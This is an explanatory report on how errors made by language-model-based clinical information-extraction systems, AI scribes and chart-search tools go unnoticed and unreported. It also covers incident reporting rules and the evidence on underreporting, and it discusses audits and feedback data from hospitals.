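# Detecting unreported errors in deployed clinical information-extraction systems

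## What clinical extraction systems do and how their errors stay hidden

Clinical information extraction is the task of turning free text in patient records into specific facts, such as a diagnosis, a dose or a tumour stage. Clinicians write much of the record as prose, including letters, scan reports, operation notes and discharge summaries, which a hospital cannot count or sort. *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* (Posta, Figler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people still do most of the conversion by hand for cancer registries and research on past cases. Software can do part of the work. Early programs relied on word lists and hand-written rules. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) dates the present generation from 2023. Its programs use large language models, which are trained on very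 large amounts of text and generate text in response to a written instruction.

Hospitals install these systems to save staff from reading records. In routine use, staff may therefore rarely compare an output with the record it came from, and the hospital may depend on complaints to learn of errors. Few complaints can mean either that the system is accurate or that its errors are silent failures, which are wrong outputs that raise no alarm and nobody reports.

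### From a report to a row in a table

Here is an invented pathology report on a piece of bowel, much shortened:

> Woman, 67. Benign polyp removed at colonoscopy in 2019. Mother had breast cancer.
>
> Right hemicolectomy, 12 March 2025. Length of bowel 210 mm. Ulcerated tumour in the caecum, 42 mm across.
>
> Adenocarcinoma, growing through the muscle wall into the surrounding fat. No invasion of blood vessels. Sixteen lymph nodes, all free of tumour. Stage pT3 N0.
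>
> Addendum, 20 March 2025: further sections show tumour in one lymph node. Revised stage pT3 N1.

A cancer registry, a database of cancer cases for statistics and research, might record six facts from this text, including the T stage (how far the tumour has grown into or through the organ) and the N stage (whether the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes).

CIDER, the system that Posta and colleagues built and tested on Hungarian pathology reports, follows a common sequence. The software extracts the plain text from the PDF, then builds a prompt for the language model from general extraction rules, the list of fields to fill and a description of each field. The model returns a value for each field in a fixed, machine-readable format. If the format is invalid, the software reruns the model up to three times, then skips the document if the format is still invalid. The result is one row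 in a spreadsheet, with "NA" where the report holds no answer.

The second column below lists the values the row should contain for the invented report, and the third lists wrong values that the same text could produce.

| Field | Correct value | Possible wrong value | Where the wrong value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of surgery | 2025 | 2019 | The earlier colonoscopy |
| Organ | Colon | Breast | The mother's cancer |
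| Tumour size | 42 mm | 210 mm | The length of the bowel |
| Invasion of blood vessels | No | Yes | A missed "no" |
| T stage | T3 | NA | The system left the fact out |
| N stage | N1 | N0 | The stage before the addendum |

A format check would pass every entry in the third column, because each is a permitted value for its field. In the CIDER test, the model processed 2,073 reports without producing an invalid output, but about a fifth of the tumour sizes differed from those in the manually compiled database. Some of these differences arose because a report listed several diameters and the model and the human curator chose different ones. In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they ran three language models on 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The models made errors of meaning in correctly formatted entries, and these errors were very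 hard to detect from the output alone.

### Where the systems run

Registries and research databases are the most direct use of extraction. *CIDER*'s reference data came from a Hungarian cancer registry, and *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* describes extraction for two national research programmes on COVID-19. Public health surveillance is a similar use. In *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026) searched a Sydney hospital's discharge summaries for a group of patients whom diagnosis codes mostly miss. In clinical trials, extraction can fill in the trial's data forms from the medical record. It can also screen for eligibility by comparing extracted facts with the entry criteria and producing a list of patients to approach. Staff then have much less reason to open the records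 of patients who are not on the list.

Two newer kinds of product do related work. A chart-search tool uses a language model to summarise one patient's record or answer questions about it. An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation.

Chart-search tools and scribes differ from extraction systems in two ways that affect error reporting. An extraction system fills fixed fields, and a reviewer can usually mark each one right or wrong. Chart-search tools and scribes produce prose, so the reviewer has to judge whether a sentence misleads or whether a missing detail mattered. Their output also has an immediate reader. The clinician who held the consultation remembers at least some of it when the scribe's draft note appears, whereas a registry entry may never reach anyone who has met the patient.

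Researchers have published little on extraction systems in daily use, and the Hungarian, Sydney and endometriosis studies all scored existing records retrospectively. Much of the evidence on how clinicians notice and report errors comes instead from chart search, scribes and decision support software, which gives alerts or advice about a patient's care. People read the output of those tools attentively, so this evidence probably overstates the chance that somebody catches an error in an extracted table.

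### How the errors arise

An omission is a fact in the source that should be in the output but is missing, like the T stage in the table above. A commission error is a fact in the output that is invented, altered or attributed to the wrong person or date. The other five wrong entries are commission errors.

Commission errors are easiest to trace in older rule-based programs, because anyone can inspect their rules. *ContextD*, a study of Dutch medical text, describes one such algorithm, ConText, which searches the sentence around a medical condition for trigger phrases, such as "no signs of" before the condition or "ruled out" after it. If it finds none, it labels the condition by default as present, recent and the patient's own. A single missed phrase can therefore turn an absent finding into a present one, an old illness into a current one or a mother's cancer into her daughter's. Language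 models have no written defaults like these, but they make similar errors.

Negation is a frequent cause of errors. In *A Taxonomy for Advancing Systematic Error Analysis*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran two Mayo Clinic systems, one for signs of delirium and one for falls, on records from two other healthcare providers. Of the 2,804 errors they collected, 608 involved negation. Li and colleagues found that errors by newer language models were concentrated in reports with many negated or conditional findings.

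Errors about time often involve facts that were once true. A discharge letter may list a drug that doctors stopped when the patient was admitted; *Replicating medication trend studies using ad hoc information extraction* gives the blood-pressure drug ramipril as an example. In the Sydney study, the chosen model, Llama 3.3, wrongly marked 71 patients as currently injecting drugs, although none of their summaries explicitly mentioned current use. It also had trouble telling the patient's drug use from someone else's.

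Models differ greatly in how well they extract family history. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on finding a family history of diabetes, high blood pressure and related conditions in Brazilian cardiology records. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.96 and the worst 0.56.

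Models can also invent data. In *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, the most common single error, made in 75 cases, was a Llama model using scan measurements that did not exist.

Omissions tend to have other causes. In the study by Fu and colleagues, missed facts came mostly from implied meanings, synonyms, unusual word forms and spelling. In *MedError*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,187 further errors from four systems, of which 480 were missed facts and 707 were false ones. The systems often missed that a patient needed help moving, for example from bed to chair, because staff describe this in many ways and often only imply it. For falls, the systems instead produced many false findings, because "fall" has several meanings. These two studies used rule-based programs and earlier, smaller language models as extractors, so the proportions may not hold for current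 systems.

Sometimes the record contradicts itself. One note in the Brazilian study contains the doctor's shorthand for "denies diabetes", but the patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug, and has a blood test result consistent with the disease. Two models recorded no diabetes and three recorded diabetes. Whether the first two made an error depends on the review standard, the rule for what counts as an error. If the standard is what the doctor wrote about the diagnosis, "no diabetes" is correct. The Brazilian researchers used the patient's actual condition as the standard, so they counted it as wrong.

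### How researchers count errors

Researchers score a system against a reference standard, the answers they treat as correct. In Sydney, one doctor read all 859 discharge summaries and found 149 patients with current or past injecting drug use. The counts for Llama 3.3 below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Injecting drug use | No injecting drug use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the patient | 122 | 1 | 123 |
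| Model did not flag the patient | 27 | 709 | 736 |
| Total | 149 | 710 | 859 |

Sensitivity is the share of real findings that a method detects, here 122 of 149, or 82%. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients without the finding whom the method flags, here 1 of 710. For any method that looks for errors, sensitivity is the share of real errors it detects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it wrongly flags.

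The overall figure can conceal a weak spot. Among the 28 patients aged 52 or over who had injected drugs, the model missed 13.

Reference standards contain errors too. Of the 2,804 apparent errors in the study by Fu and colleagues, 1,634 were gaps in the human annotation. Negation accounts for about half of the rest. *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction* reports a similar effect in French clinical texts. For rare-disease diagnoses, 53% of the facts a model extracted matched the reference exactly, but human reviewers accepted 85% as correct. Strict comparison also penalises detail. In the CIDER test, "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" counted as a mismatch because the human curator had entered only "adenocarcinoma". A disagreement with the reference is therefore a reason to check the source text, since either side could be wrong.

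### From an error to a report

Suppose the system records N0 in the registry for the woman in the invented report, because it took the stage from the body of the text and ignored the addendum. The registry now counts her among patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Five things have to happen before the hospital can learn from this error, and it can go unnoticed at each step.

Nothing marks an error when the system makes it. Chen and colleagues propose that a hospital send an output to a human reviewer when it fails a format check, when the model's confidence is low or when the document is unlike those the system normally handles. An incorrect N0 extracted with high confidence from an ordinary pathology report would meet none of these conditions.

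An extraction error can stay hidden when nobody compares the entry with its source. The surgeon who discussed the addendum with the patient would recognise the mistake at once, but she has no reason to open the registry. A data manager who opens it sees a plausible stage among other plausible stages. A statistician may look only at totals, and often the next user of the table is another program. Even people who review entries may miss the worst cases. The best model tested by Li and colleagues got 86% of fields right on average but fewer than 65% on a few reports, and the researchers warn that a reviewer used to occasional errors may overlook such a report.

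A missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is no entry to check. The reader discovers the omission only by already knowing the fact or going back through the whole source. In the Sydney counts, a nurse who checked every flagged patient would read 123 summaries, find one mistake and conclude that the system was nearly perfect. That check would not cover the 27 missed patients, who are among the 736 the model did not flag.

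Empty fields are also too common to arouse suspicion. In the hand-made Hungarian database, 1,136 of 2,073 records had no T stage and 1,588 had no N stage. Some databases do not even leave a blank. Jesus and colleagues coded a condition as absent whenever the notes did not mention it, a common practical choice whose limits they acknowledge. A condition that the model missed is then recorded the same way as one the patient does not have.

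A researcher who notices that the N0 is wrong may fix it only in her own copy of the data, which leaves the error in the registry. If she corrects the registry, she erases the evidence of the extraction error unless the software also stores the old value. She may also leave the error alone because she cannot edit the field or because the N stage does not matter for her study.

**The reader may or may not report the error.** Correcting it does not count as reporting it. Some products offer point-of-use feedback, which lets a clinician send a rating or comment from inside the tool, but a spreadsheet exported from an extraction system has no such feature. The other main route is an incident report, a formal report of harm or a near miss to a hospital, safety body or regulator. A researcher who finds one wrong stage in a research table may reasonably think it does not qualify, because it has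 harmed nobody she can name.

**The hospital may fail to trace an error report to the system.** When someone reports that a patient's stage is wrong in the registry, the cause could equally be a typing mistake or a late addendum. Whoever receives the report has to know that software produced the entry, and which version. Chen and colleagues recommend logging, for every run, the versions of the model, the instruction and the list of fields, as well as the input document, the check results and any human edits. Without such a log, staff may rerun the document on a newer version, get N1 and close the case as unexplained.

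A count of reports therefore depends on the habits of readers and record-keepers as well as on the number of errors. Several methods avoid this dependence because they do not wait for anyone to complain:

- an audit is a planned check of selected outputs against the source record, and would find the N0 if this patient were in the sample;
- a reference check compares an output with a second source of the same fact, such as the stage that the treating team entered elsewhere;
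- a known-answer test runs a test record whose correct extraction is fixed in advance through the system repeatedly, and the invented report could serve as one;
- an LLM judge is a second language model that looks for errors in the first system's output.

If the method relies on human reviewers, a hospital can test them too by planting errors in an output, such as an N0 in place of an N1, and checking whether the reviewers catch them.

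## Incident reporting systems and what they miss

Hospital staff can use their existing formal systems for reporting harm to report a wrong fact that software has extracted. The report may then go to a patient safety organisation, the manufacturer and a regulator. At each step, somebody has to decide whether to pass it on, and the law may not require this if the software is not a regulated medical device.

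### The route of a report

Suppose the wrong N0 from the invented pathology report also appears in a summary that an oncology clinic uses. Doctors usually offer chemotherapy after surgery when bowel cancer has reached a lymph node, so the patient could miss a treatment she needs. A nurse who remembers the addendum corrects the stage before the appointment and decides to report the error as a near miss.

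A report usually starts as an electronic form in the hospital's incident system. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the inspector general of the US health department, lists the usual contents as a first-person account, the effect on the patient and, if known, the cause. Most systems accept reports from any member of staff, and some also accept them from patients and families. Safety staff read the report and decide whether to investigate. They may not see everything, because many hospitals run separate systems for infections, medication errors or complaints. In the study, safety staff had no access to information about a quarter of the events.

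A US hospital can then pass the report to a patient safety organisation, which collects reports from many hospitals, looks for patterns and sends back advice. Participation is voluntary. If enough hospitals report an error that looks like a single slip at each of them, the organisation could find that it comes from a fault in a product they all use. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concludes that the programme has fallen short in helping hospitals learn from one another nationally.

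The manufacturer usually learns of the error only if someone at the hospital reports it. It can then examine the software and correct the fault for every customer. If the product is a medical device, the manufacturer must also decide whether the event is serious enough to report to the regulator. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps device reports in a public database called MAUDE.

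### Who must report, and about what

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must track medical errors and harm to patients, analyse the causes and take preventive action. Each hospital may choose its own method.

Medical device law requires manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals to report certain events (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

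Hospitals have a narrower duty under the same federal regulation, 21 CFR Part 803. They must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Hospitals may also report malfunctions that injured nobody, and individual clinicians may write to the FDA, but the device rules require neither. The hospital would therefore not have to report the nurse's near miss, even if the summary came from a regulated device.

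In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a paper from two groups at Duke University, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) note that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some outside federal regulation altogether. An extraction system that fills a cancer registry or a research table probably falls outside the FDA's authority too, because device law depends on what the maker intends the product to do, and counting past cases is neither diagnosis nor treatment.

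In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, explain that this class can include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device must be assessed by an outside body. The duties include logging, human oversight and reporting serious incidents, and they apply to organisations that use the systems as well as those that supply them.

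The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A tool that only fills a registry would probably fall into neither group, so these duties may not apply to it even after 2028.

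In Great Britain, manufacturers must report serious incidents involving their devices to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Clinicians and patients may report incidents through the agency's Yellow Card scheme. NHS organisations in England also record patient safety incidents in a national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events. This service is not limited to devices, so staff can report an unregulated extraction tool's error if they recognise it as a safety incident.

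Hospitals often fail to report harm events even when they are required to. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these externally, and they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79.

HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* estimated that 12% of harm events met state reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1% of all harm events. Most of the events that hospitals should have reported had never entered their own incident systems, so more events seem to be lost at that stage than later.

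### How much harm staff report

To count unreported events, researchers usually read patients' records, list the harm they find and ask the hospital which of those events staff had reported. The studies below did this for harm from medical care in general. They are evidence about people's reporting habits, and none of them tested AI.

The 2012 study by HHS OIG used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers first picked out records that might contain harm, based on diagnosis codes, readmissions and a search by nurses using a modified version of the Global Trigger Tool. Reviewers using this tool scan a record for clues to possible harm and read further if they find one. Doctors then examined 420 cases and identified 302 harm events.

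The inspectors asked the hospitals involved about each event and received answers on 293. Staff had reported 40 of those, or 14%. They had reported two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding in patients given blood thinners.

In older and smaller comparisons, most harm also went unreported. Classen and colleagues (2011) applied the Global Trigger Tool at three US hospitals and found far more harm than staff had reported voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed studies of drug reactions and concluded that most never reached the reporting schemes.

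The 14% is the share of harm that staff reported. The share of errors they reported could be quite different, because the inspectors also counted harm that nobody could have prevented, such as a known side effect of a correct treatment. The true share of harm reported could also be higher than 14%, because hospitals were answering about two years after the events and may have failed to find some reports.

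The overall reporting rate of about one in seven is an average of very unequal rates. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events linked to catheters. A hospital cannot estimate its number of events by multiplying its reports by seven, because the right multiplier depends on the kind of event, and nobody knows the multiplier for extraction errors. A rise in reports can also be hard to interpret. Ten of the administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed pointed out that it may reflect more events or better reporting.

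A decade later, HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the denominators.

| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
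| Hospitals that answered | 189 | 154 |
| What counted as captured | Entry in an incident reporting system | Entry in an incident reporting or other surveillance system |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

The 86% and 49% figures do not measure the same thing, although TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* treats the fall from one to the other as an improvement in reporting. According to Fierce Healthcare, medical record reviews flagged 54% of the 94 captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from methods that do not depend on staff deciding to file a report.

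Extraction errors are unlike the events that staff report well, such as falls. A fall happens at a particular moment, usually where staff will find the patient, and hospitals train people to report it, whereas a wrong tumour stage in a registry has no such moment. Reporting rates for extraction errors could easily be lower than in these studies, although no one has measured them in the same way.

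### What the reports on AI contain

Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI, and linked 943 reports to 823 devices. Two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a smartphone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. These products are very different from software that reads clinical notes, so the contents of the reports apply poorly to extraction, but the faults in the reporting system are more relevant.

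Reports often lacked details an investigator would need. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with about 22% of reports for medical devices in general. Some manufacturers had tried to get more information from users and failed. Location and date are important for investigating extraction errors because a system may work on one hospital's letters and fail on another's, or start to fail after an update.

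The categories could also mislead. Both events listed under "death" involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report attributed the death to the device. A false negative from a heart-scan analysis was listed as an injury, but the company investigated and found that one of its analysts had made the mistake.

The number of reports about a product was a poor measure of its risk. A product with many reports may have many users or a conscientious manufacturer, and the database does not record how often a product is used. One system for sending heart-monitor alarms to staff had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people, which could kill a patient if it happened again.

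Some problems would produce no report. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors in a triage department who find their decision support software useless and stop looking at it. Nobody has been injured and the software has not broken down, so the doctors do not complain to the manufacturer, which then has nothing to send to the FDA. Similarly, a research team that distrusts extracted smoking histories may go back to reading the notes by hand without telling the people who run the extraction system.

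Other faults are visible only across many patients. In another of their examples, a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. No single prediction is plainly wrong, since a patient with an 80% chance may still be healthy, but together the predictions are far too high. The Sydney model's poor performance on older patients who had injected drugs was also this kind of fault. A doctor who came across one missed patient could not tell from that case that the model was failing in that age group.

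In 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, surveyed 124 hospital staff, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

The survey is small and counts people who remember an error rather than the errors themselves, so it cannot give an error rate for any tool. It also combines several kinds of AI, of which scribes are the most common at 37%. The 35% figure is probably the most useful result, because many of these respondents have jobs where they should receive reports of AI errors.

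ECRI has since extended its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports on medical devices since 1972, to cover AI. Anyone working in health care can report an incorrect output confidentially and for free, even if somebody caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates, tells the sender what it found and may issue a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The network accepts reports of problems in operational as well as clinical use, so it could take one on an extraction system that the FDA does not regulate. The network still depends on somebody noticing the error and suspecting the software.

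### Why people do not report

The best evidence concerns staff who do not think an event is reportable. In the 2012 study, HHS OIG asked hospitals to explain each unreported event. Administrators said staff had not considered 62% of all events reportable. The reasons they gave included that staff had seen no error (12% of all events), that the harm was an expected outcome or side effect (12%), that it was minor or quickly corrected (11%), and that such events were common (8%). The hospitals whose administrators gave interviews told staff to report any harm, but none kept a list of events that staff had to report.

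The later study had similar findings. TechTarget reports that staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness.

These reasons also apply to extraction errors. A clinician who corrects a wrong drug dose in a summary has prevented the harm, and if she does so every week, the error has become routine. Imperial College London's *Embedding AI Error Detection Into Primary Care Safety Culture* argues that general practices should treat incorrect AI outputs as safety errors rather than technical glitches, and report them. That would help only if staff also knew which of the many small errors were worth reporting.

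There is weaker evidence that lack of time keeps staff from reporting. In the 2012 study, another 25% of events were of a kind that staff normally reported. Administrators suspected that people had been too busy to report these or had assumed that a colleague would, but they were guessing about other people's behaviour long after the event.

Blame is another familiar explanation for underreporting. According to HIT Consultant, ECRI's 2026 list of patient safety concerns includes a "culture of blame" that discourages health workers from reporting. This is an expert judgement about health care as a whole, not a measure of how many reports blame prevents. A clinician may fear blame less when the software made the first mistake, but more if she signed the note without spotting it.

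That second worry is partly about legal liability. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, and Popa and colleagues explain that national rules still leave professionals unsure who is responsible when an AI output contributes to harm. In the United States, Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the MedStar Health hospital group, expects providers to carry most of the risk. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he compares AI with electronic records, where vendors' contracts typically protect them from liability. Joyce and colleagues suggest legally protecting hospitals that share information about AI errors.

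Whether liability keeps people from reporting is harder to establish. Popa and colleagues surveyed 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff in a university network in Timișoara, Romania. Respondents more inclined to change their practice to protect themselves from legal claims felt somewhat less able to explain, document and report an AI error (correlation −0.27). But the 43 who had witnessed an AI error or near miss were both more defensive and better prepared to report than the others. The study measured attitudes at one point in time and did not count actual reports, so it cannot show whether liability reduces reporting.

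In the Romanian study, nurses gave the lowest scores for access to reporting routes, forms and oversight, averaging 2.6 out of 5. In the 2012 HHS OIG study, nurses had filed 31 of the 40 incident reports. If the Romanian result holds elsewhere, hospitals are relying most on the group that feels least equipped to report AI errors, but that result comes from only 27 nurses.

Staff may also stop reporting if nothing seems to come of it. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy or practice after five. In the later study, according to Fierce Healthcare, HHS OIG had enough information on 48 captured events. Hospitals investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. Neither study tested whether seeing so few changes discouraged staff from reporting again.

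The last obstacle is specific to AI. If a reporting form has no question about AI, reporters have to mention it on their own, and they may not know that it played a part. Joyce and colleagues warn that this can lead to under-reporting or to reports that blame the wrong cause. Nicoleta Economou, one of Joyce's co-authors, said at the event where Ratwani spoke that many hospitals have no consistent way to connect a safety event with a particular AI system.

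Duke Health, where Economou leads AI evaluation, is adding an AI flag to its existing incident form. When someone uses the flag, a clinician who knows AI and the people responsible for the tool join the normal safety review. They record the cause, the severity and their response. A separate inbox takes concerns that are not safety events, such as a tool that is awkward to use. An extracted fact that was correct but badly placed, or wrong but harmless, could go there. Users can also report such minor problems through ratings and comments inside a tool.

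MedStar has a similar option on its own form, but Ratwani called it "a weak solution". A nurse who attributes a wrong cancer stage to human error has no reason to tick the box for AI. The option makes it easier to sort reports that mention AI but does little for errors whose origin the reporter cannot see, so MedStar is working towards regular tests of its AI tools.

### What reports can find that planned checks miss

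Despite these gaps, the 34 administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed relied heavily on incident reports. They knew the counts were incomplete, but they valued accounts from people directly involved, who could describe the circumstances and the step that went wrong in more detail than other methods provide. Twelve also mentioned the broad range of events that staff report.

This range matters for extraction because a planned check covers only what its designers thought of. If a clerk filed a pathology report under the wrong patient and the system extracted every field correctly, an audit comparing the extracted row with the report would find no error. A nurse who knows that the patient never had bowel surgery would see the problem, and her incident report could reveal a fault that nobody had planned to test for.

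Rare errors are also easy for an audit to miss. If a serious error occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including it. Together, clinicians may see far more outputs than any auditor could read, and one of them may recognise the error.

The 2012 study found no significant difference in reporting between lasting and temporary harm, and staff had reported only two of the 18 most serious events. A hospital can learn a great deal from a report of a severe error, but it cannot assume that none occurred because none were reported. In the case of the heart-monitor system, two reports of undelivered alerts were enough to identify a dangerous fault, but they gave no indication of how many other alerts had not been delivered.

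## What clinicians report from inside the tools

Clinicians can report an error without filing an incident report if the tool collects feedback as they use it. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, for example, describes a chart-search tool with a built-in way to flag problems. Because each comment refers to a particular output, nobody has to work out later whether software produced the error.

Clinicians send very few comments from inside the tools. Most of the evidence for this comes from AI scribes and chart-search tools. Extraction systems probably receive even fewer, because their users often have no feedback button.

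### Comments on an AI scribe in San Francisco

The largest set of comments comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where physicians in outpatient clinics could choose to use a scribe made by Abridge and type comments about any note in its app. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang et al., 2025) analysed the comments from June 2024 to October 2025. In that time, 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 consultations. Of these physicians, 55 commented, on a total of 467 consultations (0.93%).

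The researchers used software to group comments with similar content. They removed the groups that consisted of praise, sentence fragments or matters unrelated to safety (77 comments in all) and regrouped the remaining 390.

| Group | Comments | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 (18.5%) | Misspelled drug name, wrong dose, unclear instructions for tapering a drug |
| Sleep medicine | 67 (17.2%) | Missing symptoms, missing phone number for the sleep centre |
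| Wording and references to the patient | 61 (15.6%) | Misspelled name, wrong pronoun, overly formal language |
| Discussions | 59 (15.1%) | Options and risks of surgery left out |
| Attribution | 37 (9.5%) | Confusion between the patient's history and a caregiver's |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 (8.7%) | Examination findings in the wrong section |
| Assessment and plan | 32 (8.2%) | Missing or disorganised information |
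| History and plan | 28 (7.2%) | Missing diagnosis, problems that nobody discussed |

Only some of the 390 comments describe dangerous errors. Almost a quarter are in the groups for wording and formatting, and a missing phone number counts as much as a wrong dose.

A few physicians wrote most of the comments. The most active wrote 151 of the original 467, nearly a third. To reduce the influence of prolific commenters, Dai and colleagues tried keeping at most ten safety comments from each physician, which affected five physicians and cut the total from 390 to 101. Those five wrote 50 of the remaining 101, and everyone else wrote 51, so the five must have written about 340 of the 390 safety comments, or 87%.

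Dai and colleagues warn that a lack of feedback does not imply a lack of safety concerns, because physicians may correct errors without reporting them. They treat the comments as signs that safety problems exist and make no claim about how common the problems are.

### What the number of reports leaves open

The number of reports that a hospital can expect is the product of four quantities:

**Expected reports = outputs × share with an error × chance that someone notices the error × chance that a noticed error is reported**

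UCSF had 50,123 outputs and 390 reports, if each safety comment stands for one faulty note. The other three quantities are unknown. The table shows what share of the faulty notes physicians would have reported under three assumptions about accuracy.

| Assumed share of notes with an error | Faulty notes | Share of faulty notes reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 501 | 78% |
| 5% | 2,506 | 16% |
| 30% | 15,037 | 2.6% |

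All three rows fit the 390 reports equally well. In the first row, the scribe is accurate and physicians report errors diligently. In the last row, nearly a third of notes contain an error and physicians report about one faulty note in 40. The first row looks unlikely because 415 of the 470 physicians wrote no reports, but the number of reports does not rule it out.

The reports give a rough minimum for the number of notes with problems, but no maximum. If every comment was justified, at least 390 notes (0.8%) had something wrong with them, or at least 295 (0.6%) if the wording and formatting groups are excluded.

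Evidence from another kind of tool suggests the true share could be much higher than the minimum. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) used an automated check to estimate that summaries from Stanford's chart-search tool averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. That result does not apply directly to scribes, because a chart summary may draw on years of records, while a scribe's note covers one consultation.

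To choose between the rows, a hospital needs to measure the share of notes with an error. It can check a random sample of notes against the recordings, if it has kept them. Suppose reviewers find errors in 20 of 400 notes. The estimated share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%, which would mean physicians reported somewhere between 10% and 25% of the faulty notes. The reviewers' count and the count of physician comments would have to cover the same kinds of problem. If the reviewers ignored clumsy wording, the hospital should leave out comments about it too.

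An audit like this would still not explain why so many errors went unreported. In the 5% row, physicians might notice half of the faulty notes and report about a third of those, or notice only a sixth and report nearly all of them. These cases need different remedies, because an easier feedback form can help only with errors that physicians notice.

A hospital can plant errors in drafts to measure how often physicians notice them. It can also compare each draft with the signed note to find errors that physicians corrected without comment. Many hospitals may not collect this information. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting*, an opinion piece about scribes in general practice, complains that a doctor's correction usually leaves no record of the error.

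### Reports from other hospitals

The share of errors that clinicians report can change while a tool is in use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chart-search assistant at a university hospital in Brussels. Users could give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose a reason and add a comment. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then offered the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people sent it 20,225 messages and gave 190 ratings, fewer than one per hundred messages.

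Thumbs-down ratings fell from 2.7% of answers to about 0.5%, more likely because people had stopped rating answers than because the assistant had become more reliable. Thumbs-up ratings fell just as steeply, and the negative share of all ratings rose slightly, from 47% to 53%.

Griot and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the pilot to enthusiastic volunteers who knew that researchers were studying them. The later users also included people from different professions, so the change does not show how any one person's habits developed. The researchers conclude that hospitals should not rely on ratings alone and suggest checking random samples of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers.

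Some of the Brussels ratings also didn't reflect whether the answer was correct. One user gave a thumbs-up to an answer about an eye operation but added a comment that began with three exclamation marks. The surgeon's letter described operations on two different muscles of the right eye, and the assistant had assigned both to the same muscle. A count of thumbs-down ratings would miss this commission error. Another user gave a thumbs-down for a hallucination because the assistant wrote that doctors were considering palliative care, which the notes did not mention. The user added that it was true.

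**A small pilot can produce no reports of serious errors even when the tool makes them.** *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at University Hospital Bonn in which 22 radiologists used a language model for seven days in July 2025, with ready-made instructions for ten tasks. Asked at the end of the week about critical errors, meaning mistakes that could harm a patient if left uncorrected, the radiologists reported seeing none in six of the ten tasks.

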